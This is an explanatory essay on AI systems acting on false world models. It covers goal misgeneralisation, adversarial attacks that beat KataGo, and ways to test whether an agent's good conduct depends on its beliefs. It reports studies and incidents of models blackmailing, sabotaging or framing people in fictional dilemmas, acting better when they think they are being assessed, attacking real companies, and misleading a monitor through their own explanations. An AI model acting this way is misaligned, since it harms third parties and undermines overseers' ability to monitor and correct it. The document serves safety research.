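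Such errors are hard to avoid because a planner searches for the plan with the best predicted result, and sometimes a plan looks best only because the model mispredicts its result. Maes and colleagues suspect that this happened to a fourth system, TD-MPC2, which succeeded in only 12 per cent of attempts even in familiar conditions. It had learned from a fixed set of recordings, and its plans led to states unlike any in the recordings, where its predictions were unreliable.

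A system may still be able to detect when its predictions are unreliable. In *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable*, Hansen and Wang (2026) trained a world model with 350 million weights on video from 200 simulated tasks. Its video looked convincing but was sometimes wrong. In the game Pong, for example, the ball could jump back into play after a point. The model could also draw the walls of a maze it had seen in training when it was shown an unfamiliar one.

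Hansen and Wang tested three warning signals, none of which requires knowing what really happens next:

- They turn the predicted state into a picture and back again, and measure how much it changes.
- They measure how much the prediction is still shifting in the later stages of its calculation.
- They repeat the prediction with different random noise and measure how much the results disagree.

Busy scenes raise all three signals, so the researchers divided each signal by the amount of motion. On 9,000 held-out sequences, each signal had a rank correlation of about 0.80 with the error in the predicted video. The errors were concentrated in situations that were rare in the training data.

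These signals predict errors in the video, which is not the same as predicting failed plans. Another of Hansen and Wang's experiments shows how different the two can be. They trained the model further on ten new tasks, using 50 recordings of each, made in different ways. The table compares the model's video accuracy with that of a simple baseline that repeats the last real image. A negative number means the model did worse than the baseline. The planning score runs from 0 to 1, and random actions score 0.118.

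| Source of the new recordings | Video accuracy (decibels above baseline) | Planning score |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | −12.5 | 0.276 |
| A robot that did nothing | +0.7 | 0.163 |
| Random actions | +2.7 | 0.228 |
| Actions chosen to raise a warning signal | +3.0 | 0.325 |
| Expert actions | +2.8 | 0.362 |
| Human players | +3.9 | 0.362 |

Before further training, the model's video was far less accurate than a frozen picture, yet planning with it scored more than twice as high as acting at random. Further training on recordings of a robot doing nothing made the video much more accurate but the plans worse, probably because the recordings contained no information about the effects of moving. The planning scores come from only three attempts per task, so small differences may be due to chance.

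The warning signals were useful for deciding what data to collect. With recordings chosen this way, the model achieved about 90 per cent of its planning score with expert recordings. Hansen and Wang have not tested the signals on real robots or on much larger models.

### A competent agent with the wrong goal

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) studies agents that keep their abilities in new conditions but pursue a goal other than the one their developers trained them for. This failure, called goal misgeneralisation, can be more dangerous than incompetence, because a capable agent can bring about worse situations than one that gets stuck. A system that gets worse at its task also gives its users a sign that something is wrong.

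A well-known example is CoinRun, a video game in which the agent gets a reward for reaching a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When researchers moved the coin, the agent still avoided monsters and obstacles but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end.

The agent could have run past the coin because of a wrong belief or a wrong goal. An agent that wanted the coin but believed that coins are always on the right should change course when it sees one elsewhere, while an agent that only wanted to go right would run past it. The behaviour fits a wrong goal, but it isn't conclusive, because the agent may never have learned to recognise a coin as something separate from the end of the level.

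Langosco and colleagues also studied the agent's two parts: the actor, which chooses the actions, and the critic, whose predictions of future reward guide the actor's training. The critic gave high values to images from the end of the level, whether or not they contained a coin. So it had apparently learned, wrongly, that the end of the level brings the reward.

The actor didn't act on that prediction either. When the researchers let the agent pass through the wall at the end of the level, it kept running right in all 114 cases, although the critic's prediction was highest just before the wall. Under the definition used here, the critic's prediction wasn't a belief of the agent, because it didn't help predict what the agent would do. Correcting the critic's prediction after training would not have made the actor go for the coin.

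An agent in another game seems to have had both a wrong goal and a wrong belief. It got a reward for opening chests, and each chest needed a key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was a good strategy. When there were twice as many keys as chests, the agent still went out of its way to collect them all, although it could use only half. It also sometimes spent the rest of the game trying to reach the keys in the corner of the screen, which only showed the ones it already had. An agent that understood the display would stop chasing those keys, but it might still collect too many of the others.

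More varied training largely solved the problem in CoinRun. Placing the coin randomly in 2 per cent of the training levels made the agent much more likely to pursue the coin. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that an agent trained with coins throughout the last fifth of the level could find them anywhere. In *CoinRun* (2023), an agent learned the intended goal by continuing to train on levels with the coin in other places, without reward information from those levels.

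More varied training data can also correct a model's errors about causes. *Learning Implicit Causal World Models from Multi-Agent Demonstrations* (Ghosh, 2026) gives the example of a self-driving car that learns to start moving when the car beside it does, instead of when the light turns green. Ghosh trained world models on simulated multi-agent tasks and replaced some of the agents' usual actions with random ones. This broke the link between what one agent did and what the others were about to do. The more random actions the data contained, the smaller the models' errors were when the agents later behaved differently. In the best case, the errors fell by a factor of about 100.

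### Superhuman Go with one faulty concept

The Go program KataGo had the right goal but a false belief. In Go, two players place stones on a grid and capture a connected group of enemy stones by filling every empty point next to it. KataGo learned mainly by playing against itself, and it plays far better than any human.

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained a program solely to beat a fixed copy of KataGo. The attacker lures KataGo into forming a large ring of stones, then surrounds the ring and captures it. It is weak at Go in general and loses to amateurs. An expert player on the team learned the method from the game records and won more than 90 per cent of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot. He even won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start.

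In the games it lost, KataGo typically put its chance of winning above 99 per cent until shortly before the end, often until one move before the capture. It was playing to win, but it wrongly evaluated its ring as safe. Its designers built in the rules of Go, so it could always work out correctly what a move would do to the board, but it misjudged which groups could survive.

KataGo searches through possible future moves to check its evaluation of a position, but searching more didn't remove the fault. In December 2022, KataGo's developer introduced training on games that start from positions with rings, but that didn't remove it either. The table shows how often the attackers won.

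| Version of KataGo | Attacker | Search steps per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022, before the defence | Original | 4,096 | 97% |
| 2022, before the defence | Original | 10 million | 72% |
| May 2023 | Original | 32 | 0% |
| May 2023 | Retrained | 4,096 | 47% |
| December 2023 | Retrained | 4,096 | 65% |
| May 2024 | Retrained | 65,536 | 56% |

The Go program KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players with 4,096 search steps per move. Ten million steps take more than an hour per move on expensive home computers. The original attacker won none of 50 games against the defended version of KataGo, even when KataGo searched very little, but the defence didn't work against attackers that had trained against this new version.

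The last two rows come from *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* by Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), who also tried stronger defences. Over nine rounds, they trained an attacker to beat KataGo and KataGo to beat the attacker. With enough search, the final version of KataGo won nearly all its games against the earlier attackers. A new attacker, trained with less than 5 per cent of the defender's computing power, still won 81 per cent of games when the defender used 512 search steps per move. According to the project's page, *Iterated adversarial training*, this fell to 4 per cent at 4,096 steps, so more search sometimes helps. But the last attacker from the nine rounds won 42 per cent of games even at 65,536 steps.

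A Go program built on a different type of network also lost to ring attacks, so KataGo's design doesn't explain the fault. Tseng and colleagues think self-play is a likely cause. An opponent with the same blind spot won't exploit it, so the false belief survives, much as in a self-confirming equilibrium.

A little variety in training was enough to correct the CoinRun agent, but KataGo stayed vulnerable after training on thousands of examples of rings. One reason may be that only the coin's position changes, whereas rings differ in size, location and the stones inside them. People find the different rings about equally easy to deal with, but KataGo didn't carry over what it had learned from one kind to another. The attackers also searched for gaps in the defence, and in one case found a different weakness, in which KataGo gives away two stones and a rule against repeating positions then stops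 it from recapturing. This attack beat the December 2023 version in 91 per cent of games at 512 search steps.

The latest version Tseng and colleagues tested is from May 2024. KataGo's training site added a very strong new network in April 2026, but strength in ordinary games doesn't show whether a program judges rings correctly. Professionals and amateurs had used KataGo since 2019, but Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited the fault before they did.

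### What decides the outcome

The effect of an error in a world model depends on where the error is, whether the system's actions rely on it, and whether the system can detect it in time.

A missing bridge matters only on rounds where the robot would use it to cross the river. If another bridge is closer, the robot takes the same route whether its belief is true or false. A robot with a camera can see the gap and turn back, so it arrives late but does no damage.

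In the renumbered street, the camera helps only if the robot reads the door numbers. If the robot checks only that there is a house where its map shows one, it finds nothing that conflicts with its belief that it delivered the parcel correctly. KataGo got evidence that its ring was in danger, but often too late to save the stones.

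## When a system with a wrong world model can be trusted

Nobody can check every belief a system holds, so people who rely on a system need another reason to expect it to behave correctly. They may have tested it in the conditions where they will use it, or verified the part of its world model that matters for that use. The system may also act the same way whether or not a doubtful belief is true, or it may detect its own errors and stop. Each of these reasons depends on a different assumption.

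### Tested behaviour within known limits

The attraction of testing is that it needs no theory about what is inside the system. Suppose a delivery robot makes *n* deliveries without an accident, and future deliveries will be like those. If its accident rate is *p*, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5 per cent gives

*p* ≈ 3 / *n*

After 3,000 accident-free deliveries, the owner can therefore be 95 per cent confident that the accident rate is below one in 1,000, whether the robot's map is perfect or badly wrong. The weak point is the assumption that future deliveries will be like past ones. The owner has to know which differences matter, and few people would have guessed that a new background colour could stop a robot from pushing a block.

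A test can also measure the wrong thing. *Humanity’s First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) contains 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many of the mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them, grouped into families of four close variants. On a single try, the five best of 18 models answered 96 to 98 per cent correctly, and they succeeded at least once in every family. But when they had to answer all the variants correctly on repeated tries, their average fell to 86 per cent. They were nearly always able to do the task, yet on average they made at least one mistake in about 19 of the 136 families.

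Kelly and colleagues started each family from a question that at least one of five earlier models had got wrong at least once in four tries, so the 86 per cent is not an estimate of how reliable these models are at easy tasks in general.

How the errors are distributed matters as much as how many there are. If a model had an independent 3 per cent chance of error at each step, it would finish a 20-step job without a mistake only 54 per cent of the time, and nobody could predict where a mistake would occur. But in this exam, 73 per cent of the wrong answers were on visual perception questions, where extra reasoning helped much less than it did with text. A company could use that pattern to limit what the system does, for example by having a person read the pictures.

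Many safety tests describe a situation in a few sentences and ask the model what it would do. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026) argue in *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* that the answers provide little evidence of how an agent built on the same model would behave. An agent runs inside a scaffold, which is software that feeds it information, gives it tools and carries out its commands. So it receives different inputs from a model answering a questionnaire, can take far more actions, gets feedback from its surroundings, and processes information differently, with the help of memory and planning.

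In one of their examples, a model reads in a questionnaire that its weights will be retired tomorrow and answers whether it would secretly copy itself. A real agent would instead see lunch plans, a fire safety policy, a list of files and a cheerful email about a new version, and would have to work out what the email meant. This difference is especially important for false beliefs, because the questionnaire supplies the facts and so cannot show what the model does when it gets them wrong.

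Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young call their evidence preliminary. It includes findings that models that refuse harmful requests in conversation often carry them out as agents. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) describes an experiment that further supports their argument. The researchers trained one copy of a model on 230,000 documents about AIs that choose well, another on as many documents about AIs that choose badly, and a third on neither. On multiple-choice questions about similar situations, the three copies ranked in the expected order. When they acted as agents, with chances to break rules secretly or cheat on impossible coding tasks, their average scores did not differ significantly. A developer who had used only the multiple-choice questions would have concluded that the training worked.

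### A world model that people can inspect

People could try to prove that a system is safe instead of sampling its behaviour. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes a design with three parts: a mathematical model of how the system affects the world, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that proves the system meets the specification in that model, or bounds the probability that it does. A proof can cover every situation the model describes, including very rare ones that nobody tested. AI systems now write computer-checked proofs of major theorems, so finding the proof may become the easier part.

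The harder part is getting the model right. Suppose someone proves that the delivery robot never leaves the road, but the proof uses a map that still includes the demolished bridge. The robot may still drive into the river, even though the proof is valid.

A simple bound shows how much accuracy such a proof needs. Let ε be the proven limit on the probability of harm in the model, *T* the number of steps the system takes, and *d* the largest error in the model's probabilities at any one step, measured by total variation. Then

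probability of harm in reality ≤ ε + *T* · *d*

Suppose the proven limit is one in a million and the model's error is 0.0001 per step over 1,000 steps. The bound on the risk is then about 10 per cent, nearly all of it from the model's errors. The real risk could be far lower, because many errors are unrelated to harm, but the proof would not show that.

One remedy is to prove the result for a range of models instead of one. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a related approach, a "Scientist AI" that has no goals of its own. It forms theories to explain what it observes and answers questions by weighing all the theories that fit. It could act as a guardrail for another system by estimating the probability that a proposed action would cause harm and blocking the action if that probability is too high. But if every theory it considers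 is wrong, it can become confident in a false one, just as the instructor became confident that criticism improved her students' performance.

When a world model is wrong, it helps if the model is explicit rather than implicit, because people can compare its predictions with what happens and stop the system when they differ. But explicit models are most convincing in small, closed settings. The ledger that blocked every attempt to use ore that didn't exist worked because it held a complete record of a simulated mine. Nobody has a comparable record of a city, let alone of how the people in it will react to an AI system.

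### Behaviour that doesn't depend on the belief

If a system declines a harmful act whether or not it thinks the situation is a test, a wrong belief about this can't make it do harm. Developers then don't need to correct the belief, or even find out what it is. But it is hard to get a system to behave this way in situations its training didn't cover.

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) provides some of the best evidence that training can carry over. It compares how several kinds of further training affected Claude Sonnet 4's behavior in three fictional dilemmas, in which the model could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

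| Further training | Amount (tokens) | Average rate of misaligned behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 22% |
| Examples of an AI resisting similar temptations | 30 million | 15% |
| The same kind of examples, with reasoning about ethics | 30 million | 3% |
| More examples with reasoning | 85 million | 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million | 1% |

In the last row's examples, the user has the dilemma and the AI only gives advice. These examples look quite unlike the test, but training on them worked as well as 28 times as much training on situations resembling it. The quality of the advice was crucial. Claude rewrote each answer before it was used in training, to fit the constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why. Without this step, the rate was 19 per cent.

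Claude Sonnet 4.5 was trained on situations close to the test, where it almost never resorted to blackmail. But in situations far from that training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, so its near-perfect score was a poor guide to how it behaved elsewhere.

In another experiment, Kutasov and colleagues trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories about AIs behaving well, and the blackmail rate fell from 65 to 19 per cent. OpenAI's documents about well-behaved AIs also improved behaviour in a blackmail scenario, but they didn't significantly improve average scores when the models acted as agents. OpenAI's result may have been weaker because it gave its models no safety training afterwards. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) found that two models with identical alignment training can adopt different values if they are first trained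 on different documents, so the documents may work partly by changing what a model learns later. The lack of safety training can't be the whole explanation, because some of Anthropic's models improved when only a small amount of general conversation training followed the documents. Another difference is that OpenAI's documents described AIs in general, while many of Anthropic's described Claude.

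None of these results directly shows that the models' behaviour is independent of their beliefs, because the researchers didn't vary whether the model thought the dilemma was real. A model that had become better at recognising contrived dilemmas could also have produced lower rates of misbehaviour. One test did vary the name of the AI in the story, which is close to a situational belief. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved considerably more when the AI had a name other than Claude, so its good conduct depended partly on who it took itself to be.

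Seven months later, Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, wrote that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with the earlier document, also from Anthropic, which describes methods that carried over to a particular set of tests.

Ignoring a belief also has a drawback, because beliefs are often right. Suppose an agent runs 1,000 deletion scripts, 900 on practice copies and 100 on live databases. If it makes a backup every time, 900 of the backups are unnecessary. If it makes a backup only when it believes the database is live, and it mistakes one of the 100 live databases for a copy, it avoids the unnecessary backups but loses one company's data. The cautious rule is better if losing the data does more harm than making about 900 unnecessary backups.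 The cautious rule can be worse for more drastic actions, because an agent that refuses to break into any system, real or simulated, can't do security testing at all.

No system can ignore all its beliefs. To decline a harmful act, it has to recognise the act as harmful. Claude Opus 4.7 usually knew that it was attacking a real company, and went ahead because it falsely believed it had permission. A rule against harming real companies without permission would have depended on that same belief. Developers can make behaviour independent of particular beliefs, but they have to know which ones are likely to be unreliable.

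### Noticing the error and stopping

A system that knows when it might be wrong could cope even with errors that its developers never thought of. For this, its uncertainty has to be calibrated, meaning that events it considers 5 per cent likely happen about 5 per cent of the time. It also has to act on that uncertainty. If *p* is the chance that an action will cause a loss *L*, and asking a person first costs *c* and would prevent the loss, the system should ask when

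*p* > *c* / *L*

If asking takes £5 worth of someone's time and the loss would be £50,000, the system should ask whenever the chance of the loss is above one in 10,000. Probabilities this small are hard to check. Testers would need about 30,000 cases in which the system estimated the chance as below one in 10,000 and no loss occurred to be confident that the true rate is that low, by the same calculation as for the robot's deliveries.

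The measurements from the 2026 hacking incidents suggest that an agent can doubt its world model and still not act on that doubt. Mythos 5 usually continued after stating that its target might be real. In replays, the internal research model rarely stopped even after recognising a real company, but it always gave up its impossible task once its instructions allowed this without a penalty. Whether an agent stops therefore depends partly on whether the people who set the task let it stop without a penalty.

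A deeper objection is that the system judges its own errors with the same faculties that produced them. KataGo estimated its chance of winning at above 99 per cent while its ring of stones was in serious danger of capture. An agent may also have a reason to overlook its errors. Anthropic lists motivated reasoning as one of two alignment problems behind the incidents, along with a willingness to do harm to complete a narrow task.

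Asking a model the same question several times can expose errors that it makes only some of the time, but not errors that it makes every time. The best models in *Humanity's First Exam* succeeded at least once in every family of questions, so some of their failures would probably show up as disagreements between repeated answers.

A second judge may help more, but it should see the evidence and the proposed action without the agent's account of why the action is safe. Separate copies of the internal research model interpreted its observations more accurately than the original had during the run, but the model that monitored Mythos 5 missed nearly everything when it also read Mythos 5's explanations.

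Stopping can be unsafe. A car that stops in a motorway lane because its camera and map disagree may cause an accident, so designers also have to decide what the system should do while it waits for an answer.

### A test that varies only the belief

Developers can test directly whether a system's good behaviour depends on a particular belief. They hold the facts fixed, vary what the model is led to believe, and compare its actions. Anthropic's edited transcripts of the 2026 incidents were a test of this kind. For the agent that deletes old records, one could work as follows:

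1. Build a disposable copy of a company's systems and give the agent a task that it can finish quickly by deleting customer records, or more slowly without deleting any. If there were no harmless way to finish, the agent might refrain only because it had given up.
2. Write three versions of the surrounding evidence, such as log entries and messages. One suggests that the database is live, another that it is a practice copy, and another that somebody is assessing the agent's conduct. Keep the permissions, tools and instructions identical, and write each version in several ways so that no single phrase decides the result.
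3. Run each version many times and record what the agent does.
4. In separate copies of some runs, check what the agent believes. Asking it in the main run could change what it does next.

The table gives four invented results, as the percentage of runs in which the agent deletes the records without a backup.

| Evidence suggests a live database | Evidence suggests a practice copy | Evidence suggests an assessment | Likely interpretation |
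|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | Careful whatever it believes |
| 0 | 60 | 0 | Careful only if it recognises a live database |
| 40 | 60 | 0 | Behaves better when it thinks somebody is judging it |
| 45 | 45 | 45 | Reckless whatever it believes |

The agent in the last row also behaves the same whatever it believes, so this independence is worth having only if the behaviour is good. The agent in the second row does no harm in this test because it would knowingly delete only a practice copy. Whether to trust it depends on how often it would mistake a live database for a copy, which the developers would have to measure separately.

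The number of runs limits what such a test can establish. With 100 runs of each version and rates around 45 per cent, the difference between two versions has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points. Reducing it to 5 points takes about 760 runs of each. If the agent never deletes anything in 300 runs of a version, its true deletion rate is probably below 1 per cent.

Equal rates may also mean that the evidence didn't change the agent's mind, so the fourth step is essential, and the agent's own answers are not enough for it. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes cases where Claude Opus 4.6 seemed to believe it was being evaluated but did not say so. The researchers' tool consists of two language models. One turns a network's internal activity into a written description, and the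 other tries to reconstruct the activity from that description alone. Training rewards accurate reconstruction, not true descriptions, so the researchers checked their findings with other methods. Tools that read internal activity may become more important, because newer models do more of their thinking without writing it down. According to Lindsey, Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning.

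Checking behaviour unrelated to deleting records is also useful. If the agent believes the database is live, it should avoid running slow queries during business hours. If the evidence changes when it runs slow queries but not what it deletes, the agent probably formed the belief but ignored it when deciding what to delete.

When comparing the versions, the developers should count every run, including those in which the agent seems unconvinced. An agent that wants to delete the records may persuade itself that they are copies. Excluding the unconvinced runs in the live version would then remove many of the deletions and make the agent look safer than it is.
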